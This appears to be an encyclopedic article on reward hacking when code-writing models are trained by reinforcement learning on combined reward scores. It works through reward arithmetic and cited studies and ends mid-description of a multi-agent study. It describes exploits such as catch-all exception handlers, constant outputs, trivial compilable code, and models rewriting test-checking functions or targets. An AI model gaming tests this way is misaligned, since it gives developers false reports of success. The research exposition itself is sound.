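# Reward hacking when code-writing models are trained on several combined reward scores

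## How a code-writing model is trained on a combined reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of worked answers. The model produces an output, a procedure scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. This method suits language models that write code because a computer can compile, run and score a program without a human reader. The number that training maximises is called the reward. For code, it often combines scores for whether the program compiles, how many tests it passes, how closely it resembles a known solution, and how clean its style is. Developers use each score as a proxy for good code. Training can raise a score without improving the code, or while making it worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

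### One training step

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because, mathematically, it is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output for a given prompt. A training step begins with a prompt, such as a short description of a function to write. The policy samples several complete answers, called rollouts, generating each answer one token (a word fragment or symbol) at a time. A program called a test harness then runs each rollout's code against tests and reports the result, and other tools compute any further scores.

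These separate scores are the components of the reward. An aggregation rule turns them into a single number, the combined reward. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, write the rule as a function $f$ applied to a list of $K$ scores for prompt $x$ and output $y$:

$$R_f(x,y) = f(R_1(x,y), \ldots, R_K(x,y))$$

The simplest $f$ is a weighted sum, which multiplies each component by a fixed weight and adds the results. The algorithm then subtracts the expected reward for that prompt from each rollout's combined reward to get the rollout's advantage. A gradient update raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in those with a negative advantage. The cycle then repeats with a new prompt.

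The aggregation step reduces each rollout's scores to one number, so later steps in the training cycle cannot distinguish a reward of 1.2 that came mostly from passing tests from one that came mostly from resembling a reference solution.

### PPO and GRPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) gets its expected reward from a second network, the value function, usually a copy of the language model that predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. PPO also limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the rollout, and let $A$ be the advantage. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the quantity that PPO maximises as

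$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

where clip holds $\rho$ inside the stated range. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops receiving updates once it has become more than 20% more probable, until the policy generates fresh rollouts.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the DeepSeekMath paper introduced, keeps the clipping and drops the value function. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and uses the group's own average as the expected reward. The advantage of rollout $i$ is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group standard deviation:

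$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Every token in the rollout receives this same advantage. Not having to hold a second network in memory saves a lot of space, and Lambert adds that nobody has established good practice for training a value function on top of a language model.

Suppose a group has four rollouts and the reward is 1 for a program that passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. One program passes, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The passing program gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing program gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (Some implementations divide by three instead of four when computing the variance. The standard deviation is then 0.5 and the advantages are +1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate, and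 also describes the small constant that implementations put in the denominator to prevent division by zero.)

If all four programs fail, or all four pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to learning.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify small differences in reward, which matters when the reward has several parts. Suppose all four programs fail, but one earns 0.01 for tidy formatting. The rewards are 0.01, 0, 0, 0, and the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58, if the constant in the denominator is small enough to ignore. The formatting reward therefore pushes the policy as strongly as the difference between a correct and an incorrect program did. Lambert describes a related bias towards prompts on which nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes the division. Its advantages in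 the formatting case would be only +0.0075 and −0.0025, but it also gives less weight to hard problems that only one rollout solves, and those may be the ones most worth learning from.

### Why designers add components

One reason is that test results are sparse. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that GRPO's learning signal breaks down when a model consistently fails or consistently succeeds. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaee, Jain and colleagues, 2023) used CodeT5, a code model whose 770-million-parameter version solved 1.3% of the test problems in the APPS benchmark in a single attempt before any reinforcement learning. If every problem had that chance of success, roughly 95% of groups of four rollouts would contain no passing program. The actual share would be higher because problems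 differ in difficulty. Today's models are far stronger, but the signal also breaks down on easy problems, where every rollout passes.

A score that varies among failing programs fills this gap. If one failing program compiles and another does not, or one is closer to a known solution, the rewards differ and the update has a direction, though whether that direction is good depends on the score. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, treats sparse execution feedback as the main difficulty in generating code from natural-language descriptions. It recommends using similarity scores for this task only to supplement execution feedback.

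The other reason is that developers want more than correctness. As Masud and colleagues point out, a program can meet its functional requirements and still have a security flaw, run slowly or be hard to read. Tests that check outputs don't detect these problems. So developers keep correctness as the primary reward, meaning the component closest to the real goal, and add auxiliary rewards for properties such as running time, length and format.

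The components fall into four broad types. Compiler rewards measure whether a program parses or compiles, which takes little compute to check but gives almost no information about what the program does. Test rewards measure whether the program gives the right outputs on chosen inputs, and they are usually the primary reward. Similarity rewards measure how much of a reference solution's text or structure reappears in the generated program. Style rewards cover length, readability, adherence to coding conventions and similar qualities. A static analyser or another language model may judge these.

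### PPOCoder's reward

PPOCoder, the system that Shojaee and colleagues built, is a convenient example because its reward draws on the first three families and is short enough to write out in full. When the policy finishes a program, it receives

$$r = R_{cs} + R_{ast} + R_{dfg} - \beta R_{kl}$$

The first term, $R_{cs}$, is the compiler or test signal. Where a dataset supplies unit tests, it takes one of four values:

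| Outcome of the generated program | $R_{cs}$ |
|---|---|
| Passes all unit tests | +1 |
| Runs, but fails at least one test | −0.3 |
| Stops with a runtime error | −0.6 |
| Does not compile | −1 |

When there are no tests, $R_{cs}$ is +1 for a program that compiles and −1 for one that does not. Shojaee and colleagues used this compiler-only signal for two of their three tasks, code completion and translation between programming languages. They used the four-level signal only for the third, program synthesis on APPS, which has 21 tests per problem on average.

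$R_{ast}$ is the syntax-tree match. A parser turns the generated program and the reference solution into abstract syntax trees, which represent how expressions and statements nest, and the score is the fraction of the reference's sub-trees that also occur in the generated program. $R_{dfg}$ is the data-flow match. It represents each program as a graph whose nodes are variables and whose edges show which variable's value comes from which other, and the score is the fraction of the reference's edges that also occur in the generated program's graph. The matching procedure looks for each piece of the reference in the generated program, counts each match, and strikes it off the list. Since the denominator counts only the reference's pieces, surplus code in the generated program does not lower either score.

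The last term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is meant to keep the policy from drifting away from what the model learned in pre-training. At each token, PPOCoder takes the log-probability under the policy, subtracts the log-probability under the starting model, multiplies the difference by $\beta$, and subtracts the result from the reward. The other terms are added only once, at the end of the program. Shojaee and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 for completion, 0.05 for program synthesis and 0.01 for translation. GRPO implementations usually put the penalty in the loss function instead of the reward, and Lambert notes that many recent adaptations for training reasoning models switch it off.

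The first three terms have no explicit weights, so each has a weight of one. Passing every test instead of failing one raises the reward by 1.3 points, while the two match scores together can add between 0 and 2. Shojaee and colleagues justify including the match scores on the grounds that the compiler signal is sparse. In their experiments, the compiler signal alone improved the compilation rate only slightly, and adding the match scores improved it more.

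### Proxy, true reward and reward hacking

The true reward is what the designers want, and it is never observed during training. A proxy is a measurable score used in its place. PPOCoder's $r$ is a proxy, and so are the match scores and compiler signal it includes. Passing every test is also a proxy, because tests cover only some of the inputs a program may receive.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the failure. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

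$$J_{proxy}(\pi) < J_{proxy}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{true}(\pi) > J_{true}(\pi')$$

In words, moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

PPOCoder's formula allows such pairs. This example leaves out the KL penalty and uses invented match scores that are well within the formula's range. One policy writes a correct program that takes a different approach from the reference. Its two match scores are 0.2 each, so it earns 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. A second policy writes a near-copy of the reference with a bug that makes it fail a test. Its match scores are 0.9 each, so it earns −0.3 + 1.8 = 1.5. If the true reward is correctness, the formula ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

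How demanding is it to rule this out? Skalse and colleagues begin with a household robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only two of the rooms is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it assigns a higher score to cleaning the attic alone than to cleaning the other two rooms. So leaving something out of a reward can be harmless, as long as the omitted parts together matter less than any single part that remains. (Strictly, they may matter just as much: with equal rooms, the proxy for two rooms still passes.)

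That leniency depends on the robot having only eight possible policies. A language model assigns probabilities to its outputs and can mix them in any proportion, so a proxy can be hackable even if it ranks every individual program correctly. For example, three programs might have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and proxy rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1. A policy that always writes the middle program has a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 0.5, while one that writes the best program 60% of the time and the worst 40% of the time has 0.6 on both. The first policy scores higher on the proxy and the second scores higher on the true reward, because the two rewards space the programs differently. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all such probabilistic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it orders every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so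 useless for training. They also show that other unhackable proxies exist for finite sets of policies, a theorem that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects by adding a condition on the policies.

This definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a reward as hackable if a bad pair of policies exists anywhere, whether or not training would lead from one to the other. Practically every reward used for code is hackable by this definition, so it cannot help a designer choose between two of them. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict test, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates: a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the starting model's outputs is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the starting model. In experimental work, "reward hacking" usually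 means that the measured reward actually rose during a training run in a way that lowered the true reward or failed to improve it.

### Over-optimisation

Training on a proxy can improve the true reward at first and then stop improving it. Over-optimisation means training past that point. The standard measurements of it come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used general text instructions rather than code.

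Because human judgement, the true reward in that setting, is expensive to collect, Gao and colleagues replaced it with a large "gold" reward model, a network with 6 billion parameters that scores answers. The gold model labelled which answer was better in each of 100,000 pairs, and they used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score during training. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

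They measured progress by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. For reinforcement learning with PPO, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fitted to the data (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty coefficient above). For best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the form was $d(\alpha - \beta d)$. Some algebra on these formulas shows how much room there is for error. Under best-of-$n$ the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and is back to its starting level at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning it returns to the starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

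Larger proxy models and more training data gave better gold scores. A larger policy barely changed the distance at which the gold score peaked. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but not the gold score, so its effect resembled stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

Ordinary measurement noise would not cause the true reward to fall. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for noise that happened to raise the score. The true reward would still grow, but more slowly than the proxy, and half as fast if the true reward and the noise had equal variance. Gao and colleagues conclude that a decline in the true reward requires either a different kind of noise or some other mechanism.

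Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate how far a policy can safely be optimised to the amount of data behind the proxy. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of labelled comparisons and $K$ is the limit on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. Past $K \approx \log M$, more optimisation brings no further gain and risks harm. Because this threshold grows with the logarithm of $M$, doubling it requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons. Their experiments included code and mathematics prompts, but again used a learned reward model to score the responses.

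The coefficients in these laws have no direct counterpart for code rewards, because compilers and test suites aren't trained on preference data. The general pattern, in which the proxy reward rises while the true reward rises and then falls, is more likely to apply, though perhaps without the smooth curve. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Ibarz and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues, some with learned rewards and some with hand-written ones, in which both rewards rose together for a time before the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

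## Rewards for code that compiles and runs

PPOCoder's four-level compiler signal comes from an earlier system, *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which also trained CodeT5. Both give −1 for a compile error, −0.6 for a runtime error, −0.3 for a failed test and +1 for passing every test. The differences between these rewards determine what training encourages. Getting a program to compile adds 0.4 even if it then crashes. Replacing the crash with a wrong answer adds another 0.3, and replacing the wrong answer with a correct program adds 1.3. A program that solves nothing can therefore still gain 0.7 of the 2 points between the lowest and highest rewards.

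Training can make a failing program more probable, even though all three kinds of failure have negative rewards, if the algorithm subtracts a lower reward from the program's own. CodeRL has the policy write a baseline program for each problem, choosing the most probable token at every step, and subtracts that program's reward from the reward of each sampled program. If the baseline program does not compile and the sampled one crashes, the difference is −0.6 − (−1) = +0.4, and the update makes the crashing program more probable. Le and colleagues wanted this because it lets a weak policy learn from imperfect programs. When they compared ways of estimating the return, removing the baseline hurt performance most.

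Subtracting the group mean in GRPO has the same effect. Dividing by the standard deviation can also erase the differences in size between the reward steps, just as it magnified the small formatting reward. If three programs in a group crash and one gives a wrong answer, the 0.3 step between them pushes the policy as hard as the 1.3 step would.

### Turning a crash into a wrong answer

A catch-all exception handler is a cheap way to gain that 0.3:

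```python
try:
    solve()
except Exception:
    print(0)
```

If `solve()` crashes, the program prints 0 and exits normally. The test fails, but the reward rises from −0.6 to −0.3. The program is no more correct and arguably worse, since a crash at least alerts the user that something went wrong.

Tiered rewards can also rank programs in the wrong order. Suppose the test harness assigns −0.6 to any program that crashes on at least one test. A program that solves 20 of 21 tests and crashes on the last, perhaps because the input is an empty list, gets −0.6. A program consisting only of `print(0)` gets a higher score, −0.3, because it runs without crashing.

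The program `print(0)` earns at least −0.3 on any problem. If a policy's serious attempts either pass or crash, they average more than that only when more than about 19% of them pass. CodeT5's original success rate on APPS was 1.3%. At that rate, its serious attempts would average above −0.3 only if all of them compiled and fewer than about 6% of the failing programs crashed. On another benchmark, about half of CodeT5's programs did not compile, so always printing a constant would almost certainly have earned more than the starting policy did.

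Neither CodeRL nor PPOCoder collapsed that far. In the comparison by Shojaee and colleagues, the share of APPS problems solved in one attempt rose from 1.30% to 1.71% with CodeRL and 1.74% with PPOCoder. CodeRL helped keep its policy near real solutions by giving equal weight to ordinary supervised training on correct programs, while PPOCoder used match scores and a KL penalty. The small gains don't rule out some exploitation of the lower reward levels, since a policy could learn both to solve a few more problems and to write code that hides its crashes.

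The exception-handler exploit follows from the arithmetic of the reward, but clear experimental examples of it under CodeRL's reward ladder seem to be scarce. *Kevin* (2025) reports a related exploit in models trained to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia graphics processors. In early runs, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference implementation it was supposed to replace, sometimes wrapping it in try-except statements. *Kevin* used a different reward, and the exploit was a way to get credit for a correct kernel, not to disguise a crash. But the paper's explanation also applies here. When a model cannot write a correct program, hacked programs may be the only ones that earn a positive reward, and normalising the advantages then reinforces them disproportionately.

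### When compiling is the only requirement

Without tests, only the highest and lowest rewards remain, and a program earns +1 just for compiling. The compiler does not receive the prompt, so it cannot check whether the program does what was requested. A policy that answered every request with the same valid program would earn the maximum reward, and in Python even an empty file is valid. A +1 is also weaker evidence that a program works in Python than in Java or C++. Java and C++ compilers reject undeclared variables and many type errors, while Python's compile step checks little beyond syntax, so those errors appear only when the program runs.

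*Energy-Based Models for Code Generation under Compilability Constraints* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2021), which predates CodeRL, shows most clearly what rewarding compilation can lead to. The researchers trained a small GPT-2 model on 713,000 Python functions, after which 56% of the functions it generated compiled. They then trained it with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, using a reward of 1 for a function that compiles and 0 otherwise, and no KL penalty. The compile rate rose quickly, but the functions became much shorter and simpler. Most had a single line in the body, such as a `flush` method that only writes the word "ready". Two standard measures of diversity also improved, apparently because the outputs were so short, so a developer who monitored only compile rate and diversity would have thought the run a success.

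This example is limited because the model generated functions without any prompt, so a one-line function was not a wrong answer to anything. The policy's output only lost its resemblance to the code that people write. Korbak and colleagues also tried a reward that multiplied the compile score by the starting model's probability for the program. This reduced the resemblance further, although one might expect the probability term to preserve it. The reward was highest for the single most probable program that compiled, and every sample they print from the resulting policy is the same two-line method. Their solution was to train the policy to match the starting model's distribution restricted to programs that compile, which raised the compile rate with only a slight loss of length and complexity.

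Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback*, saw the problem coming. They warn that a compiler accepts a string of whitespace, and that in code completion the existing code may already be valid, in which case the policy has to add almost nothing. Reinforcement learning, they note, is good at exploiting this. Their system, CompCoder, uses the +1/−1 reward with several safeguards:

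- A KL penalty limits drift from the reference model, and the system alternates reinforcement learning with ordinary training on human-written code.
- Each epoch of reinforcement learning uses only a random 5% of the training data.
- Generated completions have a minimum length, equal to the number of tokens removed from the original.
- Output that consists only of whitespace counts as a failure.

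Wang and colleagues tested CompCoder on Python functions with the last 25 tokens removed. Adding only the reinforcement learning component raised the compile rate from 46.84% to 76.48%. The full system reached 94.48%, helped by a discriminator, a small network that chooses the candidate most likely to compile. Edit similarity, which is higher when fewer single-character changes are needed to turn the output into the original, stayed between 64 and 65 in all three cases. The reward contained no similarity score, so this is fairly good evidence that a compile reward with safeguards does not have to lead a model to write trivial code. But they did not run the programs against tests, and they acknowledge that compiling does not guarantee correctness.

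Few experiments from 2025 or 2026 seem to document degenerate programs under a compile-only reward, perhaps because most training on code now uses tests or a judge. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report the closest example in *BoT-GRPO*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to write small web applications with the React library. In one run, the reward came only from the compiler and a linter, a tool that flags suspicious or badly styled code. The model learned to write a minimal skeleton, with a header and a few labelled inputs, and to fill the rest with repeated or placeholder tokens. These applications compiled but displayed a blank page. The compile rate rose to about 74%, while visual quality, as rated by another model, stagnated.

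Adding a language model that read and scored the source code restored the gains in quality. With the complete reward, the compile rate levelled off between 88% and 94%, so the skeleton strategy was not even the best way to produce code that compiles. But Yang and colleagues ran most configurations only once, so the exact figures could change if the runs were repeated.

The same problem arises in formal verification, where a model writes a specification and a tool checks that the program satisfies it. A specification with no requirements always passes, and according to *SpecRL* (2026), it can score higher than a meaningful attempt that fails. *SpecRL* therefore gives these empty specifications a reward of zero.

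### Did PPOCoder's policy retreat to trivial code?

Shojaee and colleagues used the same kind of completion task as Wang and colleagues, with 25 tokens removed from the end of each Python function. Supervised training had already taught CodeT5 the task. Reinforcement learning then changed the results as follows:

| | CodeT5 | With PPOCoder |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 52.14% | 97.68% |
| Exactly matches the original | 42.61% | 42.63% |
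| Edit similarity | 68.54 | 69.22 |

They argue that since the match and similarity scores stayed stable, the higher compile rate did not come from simple, arbitrary code that is easy to compile.

The exact-match figure gives this argument almost no support, because it contains no information about what the outputs that differ from the original functions look like. All the original functions compile, so every exact match compiles too, both before and after training. The whole improvement therefore comes from the other outputs, about 57% of the total. Those that compiled made up about 9.5% of all outputs before training and 55% afterwards, so the compile rate among outputs that differ from the original rose from roughly 17% to 96%.

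Edit similarity is more useful. If an exact match scores 100, the outputs that didn't match exactly averaged about 45 before training and 46 after. If the policy had replaced them all with empty completions, their average would have fallen towards zero, so the scores rule out a wholesale collapse.

They don't rule out a milder retreat, such as stopping early. A completion that gets the first half right and then stops where the function is syntactically complete would score about 50, and it could easily lack the return statement. Shojaee and colleagues list a maximum length for this task but no minimum like CompCoder's. Their reward also included the two match scores, so training directly pushed the policy to resemble the original. The same applies to their translation results, where they cite stable scores on CodeBLEU, which includes syntax-tree and data-flow matches.

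Better evidence comes from a benchmark with tests. Shojaee and colleagues took the models they had trained to translate between programming languages, with no tests in the reward, and ran them on TransCoder, a set of functions in C++, Java and Python. They excluded functions that overlapped with the training data. Averaged over six language pairs, the outcomes were:

| Outcome of the translated function | CodeT5 | With PPOCoder |
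|---|---|---|
| Correct | 31.9% | 56.3% |
| Compile error | 43.2% | 13.3% |
| Runtime error | 11.1% | 11.5% |
| Failed a test | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| Timed out | 4.1% | 5.6% |

Compile errors fell by 29.9 points and correct translations rose by 24.4. On balance, then, about four in five of the compile errors that disappeared gave way to correct programs, which trivial code could not have achieved. The average hides some variation. From Python to C++, compile errors fell by 26.4 points, but correct translations rose by only 12.9 and failed tests by 12.1. From C++ to Python, compile errors almost vanished while runtime errors rose from 25.1% to 28.1%, as one might expect from a compile step that checks so little. (The CodeT5 figures for Java to Python add up to 110%, so at least one of them must be wrong.)

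The conclusion that PPOCoder did not switch to writing trivial code is well supported for translation. It is plausible but unproven for completion, where there were no tests.

### Which parts of the reward did the work

PPOCoder's results would be a poor guide to compile-only reward even if every improvement were genuine, because the compiler signal contributed a small part of them. Shojaee and colleagues trained versions of the Java-to-Python translator with and without it, keeping the KL penalty in every version:

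| Match scores in the reward | Compile rate without compiler signal | Compile rate with compiler signal |
|---|---|---|
| Data flow | 67.4% | 73.2% |
| Syntax tree | 80.1% | 87.4% |
| Both | 87.9% | 92.1% |

CodeT5's compilation rate started at 60.6%. Training on the two match scores alone raised it to 87.9%, and adding the compiler signal raised it another 4.2 points. A policy that copies more of the structure of valid programs will write more valid programs, even without a reward for compiling.

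Shojaee and colleagues also tested the KL penalty, using a reward with the compiler signal and no match scores. The version with the penalty had a markedly higher compile rate. This is a little surprising, because if trivial programs were the main danger, removing the penalty should have made them easier to reach and raised the compile rate, as happened when Korbak and colleagues trained without one. Shojaee and colleagues attribute the difference to the policy drifting without the penalty and losing some of what it had learned in pre-training. Their result supports using a KL penalty to keep training stable. It cannot show whether the penalty prevents trivial code, because they report only the compile rate for this comparison, and trivial code also scores well on that measure.

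For program synthesis, the models were trained on APPS with the full four-level reward and then tested on MBPP, a set of 974 short Python problems. The last column, calculated by division, gives the share of compiling programs that also passed the tests.

| Reward | Compiles | Solved in one attempt | Solved, as a share of compiling programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.1% | 3.4% | 7% |
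| Ladder only | 71.2% | 16.4% | 23% |
| Ladder and data flow | 75.4% | 21.2% | 28% |
| Ladder and syntax tree | 90.2% | 18.3% | 20% |
| Ladder and both match scores | 96.5% | 26.1% | 27% |

With the ladder alone, the share of compiling programs that were correct more than tripled, so it improved much more than syntax. Shojaee and colleagues read the table as showing a positive correlation between compiling and solving problems, which holds overall but not between the two middle versions. Using the syntax-tree score instead of the data-flow score raised the compile rate by almost 15 points but lowered the share of problems solved by 2.9 points. Ordinary variation between training runs might explain a drop of that size, but the higher compile rate brought no gain in correctness.

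## Rewards for passing tests

Unlike a compiler, a test checks part of what the prompt requires, because it specifies what the program should output for a given input. Developers who reward test results must choose a rule for turning passes and failures into one number, and that rule affects which wrong programs receive some reward.

### Partial credit or all-or-nothing

One common rule sets the reward to the fraction of tests that the program passes. Another sets it to 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. Suppose a problem's answer is always "YES" or "NO", and "NO" is correct for 13 of its 20 tests. A program that always prints "NO" gets 0.65 under the first rule and 0 under the second.

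Always printing "NO", for a reward of 0.65, can earn more on average than trying to solve the problem. Suppose the policy's serious attempts succeed with probability $p$, and the failures, many of which crash or run out of time, pass 30% of the tests on average. The expected reward for a serious attempt is then $p + 0.3(1-p)$, which exceeds 0.65 only if $p$ is above one half.

The constant program can gain ground even when the policy does find a correct solution. Here is a GRPO group with one correct program, one that prints "NO", and two failed attempts that each pass 30% of the tests:

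| Program | Reward (fraction) | Advantage | Reward (all-or-nothing) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +1.51 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Prints "NO" | 0.65 | +0.30 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Each failed attempt | 0.30 | −0.90 | 0 | −0.58 |

Under the fraction rule, the update makes both the constant program and the correct one more probable. The constant program counts as a failure under the all-or-nothing rule, so the update makes it less probable, like any other failing program.

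Balancing the tests helps a little. With ten tests for each answer, the constant program earns 0.5, but when there are only two possible answers, the better constant always earns at least that much. This trick works much less well on problems with many possible answers, such as sorting a list. The fraction rule also gives more weight to whatever the test author tested most often. If 19 tests use ordinary inputs and one uses an empty list, a program that crashes on empty lists loses only 0.05.

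The drawback of the all-or-nothing rule is a sparser signal. The policy learns nothing from a group without a fully correct program, even if each program failed only one of the 20 tests. Adding tests makes this worse. A program that passes each test independently with probability 0.95 passes all 20 about 36% of the time, but would pass all 100 tests only about 0.6% of the time. In practice the drop is usually smaller, because one bug tends to break several tests at once.

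The rule is also sensitive to mistakes in the tests. If one of the 20 expected outputs is wrong, every correct program gets 0, and only programs that reproduce the mistake get 1. Under the fraction rule, the same mistake lowers a correct program's reward by 0.05.

The tiered reward in CodeRL and PPOCoder is closer to all-or-nothing. A program that runs but fails one test earns the same −0.3 as one that fails them all, so the reward doesn't measure how close a program is to being correct.

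This arithmetic doesn't show how much the choice of rule matters in practice. To measure that, someone would have to train the same model on the same problems under each rule and compare the two policies on tests that neither had trained on.

The all-or-nothing rule removes partial credit for bad programs, but a bad program can still pass every test. The tests may be too weak to expose its faults, or the program may interfere with the test harness or contain hard-coded answers to tests that the policy knows. Many reward designs count secondary scores only when the tests pass, so an undeserved pass can also add those scores to the reward.

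### Weak tests

An incorrect program can pass weak tests without containing anything that looks like cheating. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a set of LeetCode problems. The task was to lower and rearrange the numbers in a list so that the first is 1 and each is at most one more than the number before it, and then return the largest. The model's program sorted the list and capped each number correctly but did not set the first number to 1. It passed the three tests the model could see because all three lists already contained a 1. Khalifa and colleagues call this an ordinary bug, not reward hacking, but a reward based on those three tests would have reinforced it as much as a correct program.

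In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues measured how often wrong programs pass the tests in TACO, a dataset of programming-competition problems in which nearly 40% of the problems have five tests or fewer. They used language models of different sizes to write faulty solutions, imitating programmers of different skill. TACO's own tests caught 89.3% of these solutions.

That sounds high, but it leaves plenty of false passes when the policy is weak. Suppose 5% of its programs are correct and 10.7% of the wrong ones slip through. Then about 10.2% of all programs pass without deserving to, and they outnumber the correct ones two to one. Most of the positive reward would go to wrong programs. (The faulty solutions came from models asked to make mistakes, so the rate for a policy in training could differ in either direction.)

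Ye and colleagues also studied how weak tests affect training. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter code model, on 10,000 random problems from the synthetic dataset KodCode. The average reward quickly approached 1, so the programs in each group had nearly equal rewards, and their advantages were therefore near zero. The model's average score on three coding benchmarks fell from 57.2 to 56.7.

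They blame wrong programs that passed the tests. But easy problems would produce the same pattern, because a policy that solves nearly everything correctly also earns rewards near 1. Their next run, which scored 57.7, doesn't separate the two explanations because it removed both problems that were too easy and problems with too few tests. Their text describes this run as still below the untrained model, but their table contradicts that. Replacing the tests on the filtered problems with stronger ones raised the score to 58.8. This is the best evidence that the tests mattered, but the 1.1-point gain could be partly luck, since they don't report the spread across runs.

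The half-point fall under the weakest tests is also small. In this experiment, weak tests mostly stopped the model from learning and did little to make it worse.

Tests with only small inputs also let through correct but very slow programs, which Ye and colleagues call slow positives.

### Interference with the test harness

The harness has to run code that the policy wrote, which may let that code affect the measurement. Depending on the set-up, the code might change the files that define the tests, stop the run before the harness records a failure, or alter how the harness compares and reports results. An all-or-nothing rule doesn't prevent this, because a program that controls the report can claim that every test passed.

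Measuring how often this happens is usually hard because nobody knows the true reward. Khalifa and colleagues avoided the problem by using a task with an exact answer. The policy receives several numbers and a target, and must use each number once in an expression that equals the target. It gets two files, one for the expression and one containing the test, and may return edited versions of both. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. An output that earns 1 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward counts as hacking. Because the task is arithmetic presented as code, the results are better evidence about tampering with tests than about programming.

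Eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters were trained using GRPO. The training reward combined the proxy with a simple score for correct formatting, and the true reward was used only for measurement. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six models got better at the arithmetic, even though the loophole was open throughout.

Khalifa and colleagues found that supervised training on data with a few cheating answers can lead a model to hack during later reinforcement learning. They collected 16,000 worked answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed their tests, a common way to clean such data. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B still hacked at a rate near zero after training on this data, but the rate rose to between 80% and 90% during reinforcement learning. In the final evaluation,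 Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 96.3% of its answers. Its true reward fell as hacking increased, so it lost some of its ability to do the task honestly. Llama-3.1-8B went through the same two stages and hardly hacked.

The smaller models needed more examples of cheating. When 5% of the 2,000 supervised examples showed cheating, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at a hacking rate of about 19%, compared with roughly 45% to 52% when the share was 10% or 20%. Llama-3.2-3B ended at around 80% with all three shares, but it got there sooner when the share was higher.

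The supervised examples also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always replaced the checking function with one that approves everything, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had discovered hacking by itself, changed the problem instead. Given the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, it reached 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and then changed the target to 175.

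In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also do this on real programming problems. They trained four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,461 hard competition problems. Their test harness had a realistic weakness because it ran inside a standard testing framework that also loaded files the model had written. The reward was an all-or-nothing test result plus a score for formatting the reasoning correctly. A second checker, isolated from the model's files, ran the same test inputs for auditing only.

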